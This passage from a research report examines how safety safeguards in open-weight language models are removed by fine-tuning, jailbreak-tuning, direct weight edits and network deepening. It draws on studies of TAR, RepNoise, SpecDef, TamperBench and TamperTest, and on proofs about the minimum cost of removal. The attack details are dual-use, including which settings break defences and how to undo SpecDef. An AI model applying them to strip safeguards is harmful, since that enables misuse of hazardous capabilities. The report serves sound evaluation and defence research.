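| Expiry | One year, or the first cheaper attack |

The claim covers a narrow family of attacks because TAR's developers reported uneven protection outside it. This makes the claim less impressive, but a developer can easily see that it concerns attackers who would give up after spending $29 on computing. Rosati and colleagues' later attack, which took 66 steps, would be grounds for withdrawing a broader claim about fine-tuning.

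### How earlier tests misled

The most detailed study of what goes wrong is *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025). They again attacked the models that two teams had released as tamper-resistant, mostly within the limits those teams had set. The two defences were TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise pushes a model's activations on harmful questions towards random noise, and its developers had reported that a protected Llama-2 chat model still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

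The original RepNoise tests always presented the attacker's examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one. The published scores fell within the range of the new ones, so the first team had measured correctly, but testing only one order had not shown how widely the results could vary. An appendix to *Representation Noising* (2024) had already disclosed the problem. At the same learning rate, the defence survived three passes over the attack data with one random seed but failed after a single pass with another. The developers had left averages over seeds out of the main paper because the results varied so much.

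TAR's results also depended on the order of the examples. When Qi and colleagues ran three of the TAR developers' own attacks five times each, every attack raised the model's score on WMDP-Bio above 60 percent at least once. If a defence fails one time in five, an attacker needs about five runs on average instead of one.

The attacks' success also depended on ordinary choices of software and settings. When Qi and colleagues replaced the defenders' own training code with a widely used library, the attacks became more reliable. A small change to how the learning rate varied during training made an erratic attack on TAR consistent. The researchers suspect that TAR worked largely by making the first few training steps unstable, which would help only against attackers who don't stabilise them.

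The test format hid some of the remaining knowledge. The first TAR model scored near chance on WMDP-Bio in the standard format, which measures only the model's preference among the four answer letters. When the researchers put the questions in Llama's usual chat format and read the full answers, the same untampered model scored above 45 percent. A second version fixed this but responded poorly to harmless biology questions.

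The attacks also turned out not to need hazardous data. Fine-tuning the second TAR model on text it was supposed to retain brought back much of the suppressed knowledge, and 100 harmless examples largely undid RepNoise. A cost estimate that included $20,000 for hazardous data would have been far too high for both.

The original TAR paper averaged its results over 28 attacks, which hid the most effective ones. Twenty of the attacks were variations of fine-tuning on the same dataset, and only two trained a small set of added weights, the type of attack that both teams found could get past TAR. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 30 percent and two raise it to 65 percent. The average is 32.5 percent, but an attacker will use one of the two that work.

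Defenders had also left whole types of attack out of their tests. The training-free attacks in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* were already well known, but nobody had systematically tried them on these defences. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports similar failures and calls for testing prompts, activations and weights before release.

This can happen without bad faith, because a team knows which attacks it designed its defence to stop and has little reason to look for others once those attacks fail.

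### TamperBench

An automatic search can do some of the trial and error that a persistent attacker would do by hand. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to run one for every pair of model and attack. Each search runs 40 trials with different settings and keeps the most harmful result that lowers the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10 percent. With 21 models and nine attacks, that makes 7,560 trials.

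The models have up to 8 billion parameters, and five of them have extra defences. Some attacks fine-tune the model on harmful examples and some on harmless ones. Another group, called jailbreak-tuning, trains the model to comply when a request contains a particular kind of jailbreak. One attack alters the model's internal activations without changing its weights.

For every model, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. A form of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84, but ordinary harmful fine-tuning scored nearly as high, at 0.82. In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no safer. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on just 64 harmful examples.

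TAR did best of the five defences and lowered the worst score by 0.12. But the protected model scored only about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45 percent for the undefended one, partly because it often ignored the requested answer format. The 10 percent limit is relative to the model's score before the attack, so an attack on the TAR model met the limit even if it left the score at only 16 percent. A checkable claim should therefore set the required general ability as a fixed score.

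But some limit is necessary. When the researchers removed it and searched only for harmfulness, one attack reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59 to 18 percent.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models each, and none held up across the attacks without making the model much less useful. They then tried a weak attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2 percent harmful data. Tuning a defence called Booster against this attack cut Qwen3-8B's score under it from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, no tuned defence in this experiment kept the score below 0.82. Developers could thus make an impressive claim about the same defence, or none at all, depending on the attack budget they chose.

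TamperBench finds the worst result within a fixed search, not the lowest cost of removing a safeguard. To get that cost, a tester would have to fix a recovery threshold, record the compute used in each trial, and report both the cheapest successful trial and the total cost of the search. The published results also cover only refusals, so they don't measure the cost of restoring knowledge that a developer filtered out.

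### TamperTest

Testing a model only before and after an attack misses what happens in between. A safeguard that holds for 400 steps and then collapses looks the same at the end as one that fails at step 50. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, therefore test the model every 100 steps of a 500-step attack and combine the results in a figure they call the tamper resistance integral:

tamper resistance = ∫ safety(t) × capability(t) dt, taken over the whole attack

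Safety at step t is 1 minus the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Multiplying them means a model can't score well by being safe but useless. The published scores are all below 1, so they appear to be averages over the attack.

An average can hide exactly what an attacker wants to know. Here are three invented models:

| Model | Safety, first 250 steps | Safety, last 250 steps | Capability | Score | Reaches 60% on WMDP-Bio |
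|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.315 | At step 250 |
| B | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.60 | 0.315 | Not within 500 steps |
| C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.315 | Not within 500 steps |

Model A's safeguard fails halfway through the attack. Model B never answers more than 60 percent of the hazardous questions, but it already answers 47.5 percent on release day. Model C stays at the level of guessing throughout and is much less useful for everything else. All three get the same score because the integral has no recovery threshold. With a threshold of 45 percent, model B would count as failed before the attack began.

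In the real tests, Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini, which had no added tamper defence, got the highest of the 11 scores, 0.358. TAR got the lowest, 0.145. TAR's average safety was 0.917, which implies about 8 percent accuracy on questions where guessing would get 25 percent. The model was probably failing to give readable answers much of the time, as it did in TamperBench.

Small differences in the scores mean little. A Llama model defended with latent adversarial training scored 0.321, and an undefended one scored 0.316. Changing the number of examples per training step moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than four times that gap. Each test also used only 100 questions.

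Dahlgren and Muhamed found that the rankings were stable across four attack datasets. But they used one learning rate and didn't search for better settings, the same omission that misled earlier researchers. By the formula used earlier, their 500-step attack on a model with 8 billion parameters would cost about 55 cents. The step-by-step curves behind the integral are more useful than the integral, since a reader can apply any threshold to them.

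### Making claims trustworthy

Independent attackers such as Qi and colleagues have done the most so far to correct cost claims, but they have mostly worked after publication and on small research models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that leading open-weight developers were thoroughly testing their models with the safeguards removed, and reported that Meta generally published no figures for the dangerous capabilities of its Llama models. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release. Thinking Machines has since reported a similar study of Inkling.

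Researchers have published only partial attack budgets. Anthropic gave the GPU-hours for its attack on GLM-5.3 and a separate estimate for an experienced team, which is more than most papers report. A full budget would also list staff time, data, failed runs and the point at which the testers gave up. Without those, a reader can't tell whether an attack failed because the safeguard was strong or because the testers stopped too soon.

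Cost curves are better than a pass mark because developers worry about different attackers. A curve plots the most harm that testers achieved at each level of spending, so each developer can check the attacker budget that matters to them. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses* contains something close to one. Against TAR on one set of harmful requests, a single randomly chosen attack setting succeeded 5 percent of the time. Trying five settings raised this to 12 percent, 20 to 19 percent, and all 96 to 26 percent. A test that stopped after one setting would have made the safeguard look about five times as strong as the full search did. If a curve is still rising where the testers' budget ends, more money would probably have achieved more harm.

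Nobody appears to have offered a prize for removing a model's safeguards more cheaply. OpenAI ran a $500,000 contest in 2025 to find flaws in the smaller gpt-oss model, but it rewarded new kinds of flaw, not lower attack costs. A prize for cheaper attacks would attract people with no stake in the defence, and judges could check an entry by testing the altered model.

An unclaimed prize would be weak evidence that a safeguard is expensive to remove, unless the prize was large. Suppose a developer offers $10,000 to anyone who can remove a safeguard for under $1,000. A researcher who expects to spend $20,000 worth of time finding such an attack won't enter, even if success is certain. Some people who find an attack may also prefer to keep it to themselves. The organisers would have to collect altered models privately, since otherwise they would be paying people to publish models without the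 safeguard.

Researchers have begun to repeat their tests of closed models. Timm and colleagues plan to update their leaderboard as new models appear and to revise the attacks as methods improve. Open-weight safeguards are retested only when a research group takes an interest. Retesting them on a schedule would cost little compared with training a model. It couldn't undo a release, but defenders would learn that a safeguard had failed, and other developers would learn not to rely on the same method.

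### Testing before the weights are public

The best test of a safeguard is to give the weights to many skilled people and let them try anything to remove it. Releasing an open-weight model does this, but if the attackers succeed, the developer learns the true cost of removing the safeguard only after it can no longer undo the release.

A developer can give the weights to a few outside testers before releasing them publicly. The testers can try every kind of tampering, but they must keep the file secure, and a handful of teams will try fewer ideas than the public would. Testers also need time. The first TAR paper appeared in August 2024, and Qi and colleagues published their results that December. A two-week trial like the one Z.AI held for GLM-5.3 could easily miss what outsiders took months to find and document even with public weights.

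A developer can also let outsiders fine-tune the model on the developer's computers without giving them the weights. Casper and colleagues note that a developer who uses such a service as a step towards release would usually want to leave the training data unrestricted, to see realistic misuse. The developer can record the cost of every attempt and shut the service down if one succeeds. But outsiders can't edit, prune or merge weights they don't have, so the trial covers only part of the attack family and leaves out the direct editing that removed GLM-5.3's refusals.

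A developer can also invite the public to attack the method before using it on anything dangerous. It could filter medicine out of a model's training data, as Rathi and Radford did, then publish the weights and offer a reward for restoring the medical knowledge at the lowest cost. Anyone could try any attack, and a successful one would only produce a model that knows medicine. The result might not carry over to hazardous biology or to a model a hundred times as large. Because filtering happens before pretraining, the trial would also need to start at least one model generation before the release that depends on it.

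## Proving a minimum removal cost

A proof could show that no attack in a stated family removes a safeguard for less than a certain cost, which failed attacks can't show. The results so far are mostly discouraging. They rule out two natural ways of getting such a proof, although they also indicate what a successful one would have to assume.

### Hitting times

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues made this precise with the count of training updates described earlier, which they call the hitting time. They treat an attack as a complete training recipe, which specifies the weights to change, the algorithm and the size of each step. The hitting time is then:

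hitting time = smallest t for which E[error after t updates] ≤ ε

The model's error is averaged over the attacker's data, and ε is the threshold. E stands for the average over anything random in the attack, such as the order of the examples.

A certificate is a number B, calculated from some property of the released model, that provably satisfies:

B ≤ smallest hitting time among all attacks in the family

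A certificate for a single attack is of little use, because the attacker can choose another. In the TAR tests described earlier, a certificate for the lowest learning rate alone could correctly guarantee more than 500 steps, but a robust certificate, which has to cover all the learning rates, could guarantee at most 66.

Because the definition averages error over random runs, it can miss attacks that succeed only some of the time. Suppose that after 100 updates, one run in five has an error of 0.5 and the other four have an error of 3. The average is 2.5, so with a threshold of 1, the attack doesn't yet count as successful. But an attacker can run it several times and keep a run that worked. Qi and colleagues found this kind of variation in attacks on TAR, so a certificate meant for release decisions should also bound the chance of an early success.

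A hitting time also isn't a price. It leaves out any preparation, and an update has no fixed price, since it may use one short example or millions of tokens. A minimum cost therefore needs a minimum for each part:

removal cost ≥ cheapest preparation + B × cheapest update

If attackers can make their updates smaller, the certificate has to guarantee more of them.

### Why sharp curvature slows training

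A developer can lengthen the hitting time by releasing weights that are slow to train further. In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues tried this by controlling curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the error changes as the weights move.

Where the curvature is sharp, a downhill step that would be safe elsewhere overshoots the minimum so far that the error rises. The attacker therefore has to take smaller steps.

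Small steps do the most harm when the error is sharp in one direction and flat in another. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and this error:

error = ½(10,000x² + y²)

Ordinary gradient descent is stable here only with a learning rate below 2/10,000. At a rate of 1/10,000, it brings x to zero in one step, but y shrinks by only 0.01 percent per step, so halving it takes about 6,900 steps. Without the sharp direction x, the attacker could use a rate of 1 and bring y to zero in one step.

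To relate curvature to the number of steps, Rosati and colleagues use a result by the mathematician Yurii Nesterov about an accelerated form of gradient descent:

k ≥ √(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² ÷ ε) − 1

- k is the number of steps.
- L is a limit on how sharp the curvature gets.
- θ₀ stands for the released weights and θ* for the best weights for the harmful task, so ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ is the distance between them.
- ε is how far above the lowest possible error the attacker is willing to stop.

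With a distance of 1, an ε of 0.01 and an L of 50, the formula gives 99 steps. Making L 10,000 times larger gives 9,999 steps, only about 100 times as many. Because the number of steps grows with the square root of the curvature, the developer needs a very large increase in curvature to get a modest slowdown.

The formula does not prove a minimum number of steps for removal. It gives the number of steps after which Nesterov's method is sure to succeed, and a particular attack may need far fewer. For example, if a model has one weight, x, and an error of ½Lx², gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/L reaches zero error in one step, however large L is. No method that uses only slopes can offer a better guarantee for every problem of this type, but that limit comes from the hardest problems, and nobody has shown that fine-tuning on hazardous text is one of them. The formula also applies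 only when the error is convex (bowl-shaped), which is not true of language models in general.

### SpecDef

Rosati and colleagues turned the idea into a method called SpecDef, short for spectral deformation. Each layer of a network stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. Increasing the largest of these stretches generally makes the error more sharply curved. SpecDef multiplies the largest stretches in a few layers by a factor α, then adds a layer next to each of those layers to cancel the effect and keep the model's outputs the same.

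The developer applies SpecDef once, before release. Treating ten layers of gpt-oss-20b takes less than 15 seconds. In the researchers' tests, scores on general benchmarks changed by at most 1 point, even with an α of 1 billion.

They also applied SpecDef, with an α of 10,000, to a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model that had undergone ELM unlearning. When they fine-tuned it on hazardous biology, the model collapsed in every run at all five learning rates, usually within about ten steps. They counted a run as a collapse, and therefore a success for the defence, when perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, doubled.

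A smaller α can help the attacker, because sharp curvature also makes the slopes steeper, which speeds up training as long as training stays stable. In a test with Muon, a newer training algorithm, the unlearned model took an average of 316 steps to pass 60 percent on WMDP-Bio at the highest of three learning rates. After SpecDef with an α of 1,000, it took an average of 140, though the results varied widely between runs. With an α of 100,000, the model collapsed at all three learning rates.

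SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, so it suits only models that nobody needs to train further. Rosati and colleagues see it as useful against accidents, such as a customer unintentionally weakening a model's refusals, but not against a determined attacker.

### Undoing the slowdown at linear cost

The attack mentioned earlier, which restores the original training speed at linear cost, rests on two theorems in the February paper. Under common assumptions about a network's inputs and activation functions, a developer who wants to raise the curvature without limit while preserving the outputs has to do it through the weight matrices. An attacker can then reverse the effect by making the network deeper. If the largest stretch in any layer is M, a network k times as deep can do the same calculation with a much smaller one:

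largest stretch after the attack ≤ M^(1/k)

If M is 1 million, a network twice as deep needs no stretch above 1,000, and one six times as deep needs none above 10. Model size and the compute for each update both grow roughly in proportion to k, the factor by which depth increases.

Raising α therefore gains the developer very little. Squaring M from 1 million to 1 trillion only doubles the depth the attacker needs. M is also limited, because common number formats can't store values above about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Even at that limit, the attacker would need a network only about 39 times as deep if training can tolerate a stretch of 10.

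In practice the attack took even less. On a Llama model with one treated layer, three added layers were enough to undo an α of 1 billion, and the model then passed the biology threshold in 30 steps. Reversing SpecDef was harder when the researchers had treated every layer of a 360-million-parameter model. The attacker's model had to be about four times as large as the treated one at an α of 100,000, and about ten times as large at an α of 10 million. SpecDef had already roughly doubled the model's size. Training slowed by a smaller factor than the model grew, from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds per step in the case the researchers timed.

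If removing a safeguard from the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example costs $175, a 20-fold increase would raise that to $3,500, or 0.04 percent of the cost of retraining.

SpecDef itself is even easier to undo. Rosati and colleagues point out that an attacker can merge each stretched layer with the layer that cancels it, and they did not try to hide these pairs. The theorem about deeper networks matters because it would also apply to a version with better-hidden pairs.

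The researchers conclude that slowing convergence can't provide security guarantees. That is fair for large guarantees, but the theorem doesn't establish a small one either. It shows that deepening the network is enough to undo the defence, which puts an upper limit on the attacker's cost. The researchers think cheaper general attacks are unlikely, but proving a minimum cost would require ruling them out.

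### Guarantees for one kind of training

A defence that blocks all fine-tuning gives up one of the main benefits of open weights. Rosati and colleagues suggested in February that future methods might slow training only on particular data, so that harmful training would stall while other training still worked. *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety*, a July 2026 paper by Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues, is about this kind of control. Rosati and colleagues later described the February and July papers as studying changes that preserve a model's outputs, with convergence guarantees "under specified attack assumptions".

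Guarantees of this sort cover only attackers who fit their assumptions. If a data-specific defence works by raising curvature through the weights, the February theorem is a reason to check whether those assumptions allow the attacker to deepen the network.

A guarantee for one kind of data also may not cover an attack, because attackers choose their own data. In statistics, a finite-sample guarantee holds for a limited number of examples, usually with a stated probability. A developer can collect examples of hazardous text and estimate how a model would learn from similar text, but an attacker's data doesn't have to resemble those examples. One of Qi and colleagues' attacks on TAR, for example, needed no hazardous text.

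*Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes a conditional safeguard meant to stop harmful training examples from changing the weights. The safeguard can survive only if it blocks all of them. The model could still distinguish harmful requests from safe ones after continued training on harmless data, which is encouraging for honest users. But an attacker can look for harmful examples that get through, or alter the part of the network that does the blocking.

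### Removing the information

Filtering and unlearning suggest a different kind of certificate. If a model contains no information about a harmful task, the attacker has to supply all of it, which ought to take many updates. In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues examined this idea using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another and is zero when the two are independent.

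For unlearning, the relevant quantity is the mutual information between the model's activations and the correct answers. If it is zero, no classifier can use the activations to improve on guessing. Li and colleagues tested a much weaker condition, showing only that some simple classifiers failed.

Even this condition doesn't guarantee slow recovery. Consider a model with a single weight, a:

output = a × X

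The input X is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the correct answer is X itself. The developer releases the model with a set to 0, so the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. The attacker's training error is:

error = ½(aX − X)² = ½(a − 1)²

The second form follows because X² is always 1. At a = 0 the slope of the error is −1, so one update with a learning rate of 1 gives:

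a = 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1

The model now answers every question correctly. Its hitting time is one update for any threshold between 0 and ½.

Perfect filtering could also produce the same model. The developer could start with a = 0 and train only the other weights, on harmless data only. The released weights would then be independent of the excluded data, but recovery would still take one update. So a certificate that depends only on mutual information and has to cover models like this one can't guarantee more than one update when the mutual information is zero. That guarantee adds nothing, because any model that starts above the threshold needs at least one update.

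The attack is quick because the input already contains the answer, and the model only has to learn to pass it on. Similarly, large pretrained models already have many useful features, which probably explains why, in the BERT-Tiny experiment described earlier, a pretrained model that had never sorted news articles learned the task much faster than one with random weights.

Information can also remain in a model without helping the attacker. In another example from the October paper, a one-weight model trains on a single harmful example, labelled +1 or −1, and then on many harmless ones. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 harmless examples, the weight ends up at about ±0.0000027, and anyone can read the label from its sign. But fine-tuning at the same rate until the error falls below 0.01 takes 19 updates, the same as for a model that never trained on the harmful example.

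### The fastest equivalent form

More generally, mutual information can't serve as a certificate because models with exactly the same outputs can train at very different speeds, as the rescaling experiment described earlier showed.

Suppose the output depends on the product of two weights, a and b. Making b ten times larger and a ten times smaller leaves the output unchanged. But the slope with respect to a is now ten times as steep, and a has only a tenth as far to move. If the attacker trains only a, at the same learning rate, training progresses about 100 times as fast.

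Language models allow a similar rescaling in their attention layers, which control how the model combines information from different tokens. Rosati and colleagues applied it to one of the unlearned BERT-Tiny models. The rescaling did not change the model's outputs, but it cut recovery from 280 steps to 25.

Mutual information is the same for both versions of that model, so any bound based on it has to hold for both. For this attack, the bound can't exceed 25 steps, even though the released version took 280. The general rule is:

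B ≤ hitting time of the fastest equivalent form

The rule still allows a large bound if every equivalent form is slow to train. A bound based on curvature avoids this problem because it can differ between forms. But if the attack family includes rescaling, the attacker can switch to the form that trains fastest before training, so a robust certificate has to account for that.

Two models can have the same outputs and the same lack of information but very different hitting times. Suppose the toy model's output is a × b × X. The output is always 0 if a is 0 and b is 1, and also if both are 0. In the first case, one update restores the correct answers. In the second, the slope is zero for both weights, so gradient descent never changes them and the hitting time is infinite. An attacker could get around this with a small random change to the weights, so the second model isn't safer if the attack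 family allows such changes.

In a test on Pythia-160M, a small open-weight model, the researchers showed how such comparisons can mislead. They attached a news-topic classifier whose activations were zero for every input, then varied the scale of the features feeding into it. At full scale, the classifier typically passed 70 percent accuracy after one update. At one-fiftieth of that scale it took 306 updates, and at smaller scales it did not reach 70 percent within 500. All the versions had identical outputs at release. But the researchers deliberately kept the learning rate fixed. An attacker who multiplied it by 2,500, the square of 50, would make the one-fiftieth version recover exactly as fast as the full-scale one.

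### What a useful theorem would have to assume

The October result rules out certificates based only on the mutual information at release. It doesn't show that filtering or unlearning is useless. The February result shows that raising curvature through the weights can't guarantee a high removal cost if attackers can deepen the network. Neither result proves that every safeguard is easy to remove.

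A certificate needs a limit on how much progress an attacker can make with each update. Many theorems about training run the other way and prove that it will succeed within a certain number of steps. A simple bound of the right kind is easy to write down. Suppose the slope of the error is never steeper than G, for any training example and any weights the attack can reach. Suppose also that the attacker uses ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of at most η. Each update then moves the weights by at most ηG and reduces the error by at most ηG², so:

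hitting time ≥ (starting error − threshold) ÷ ηG²

With a starting error of 3, a threshold of 1, a maximum slope G of 10 and a learning rate η of 10⁻⁵, the attack needs at least 2,000 updates. The proof is valid, but the attacker can choose a different learning rate, and raising it a hundredfold lowers the guaranteed minimum to 20. The attacker can also rescale the weights, which can make the slope steeper, or use another training algorithm that doesn't follow the formula.

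A useful theorem therefore has to allow for anything a weight holder can do with little compute. This includes using any learning rate or the usual training algorithms, rescaling the network, and changing its layers, and the theorem has to count the compute each one takes. It also has to cover direct weight edits, which Anthropic used to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. A minimum number of fine-tuning updates would not have applied to that attack.

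The theorem can reasonably assume a limit on the attacker's budget. It must either exclude attackers who can afford retraining or distillation, as the February paper does, or guarantee a minimum removal cost no higher than the cost of those methods.

Rosati and colleagues also leave open the mathematical questions of how to limit an attacker's progress when the model's internal features change during training, and what happens with algorithms that are unaffected by rescaling. They suggest hardware checks and encryption, which fall outside open release in the usual sense.

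Assumptions about data may be more promising than assumptions about training speed. Whatever the learning rate, an attacker can't teach a model a fact that neither the weights nor the attacker's data contain or imply. The one-weight example is consistent with this, because its single training example supplies everything the model was missing. For a field made up of thousands of unrelated facts, a theorem might establish a minimum amount of data that an attacker needs. The developer would have to prove that nothing else the model learned implies the missing facts, which is hard for a model trained on trillions of tokens. The guarantee would also cover only the amount of data and not its price.

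This approach does little to protect a limit on a model's goals, because an attacker may need very little new information to remove the limit, much as the one-weight model needed only a single example. Proving that the attacker must supply all the missing information would then establish only a very low minimum cost.
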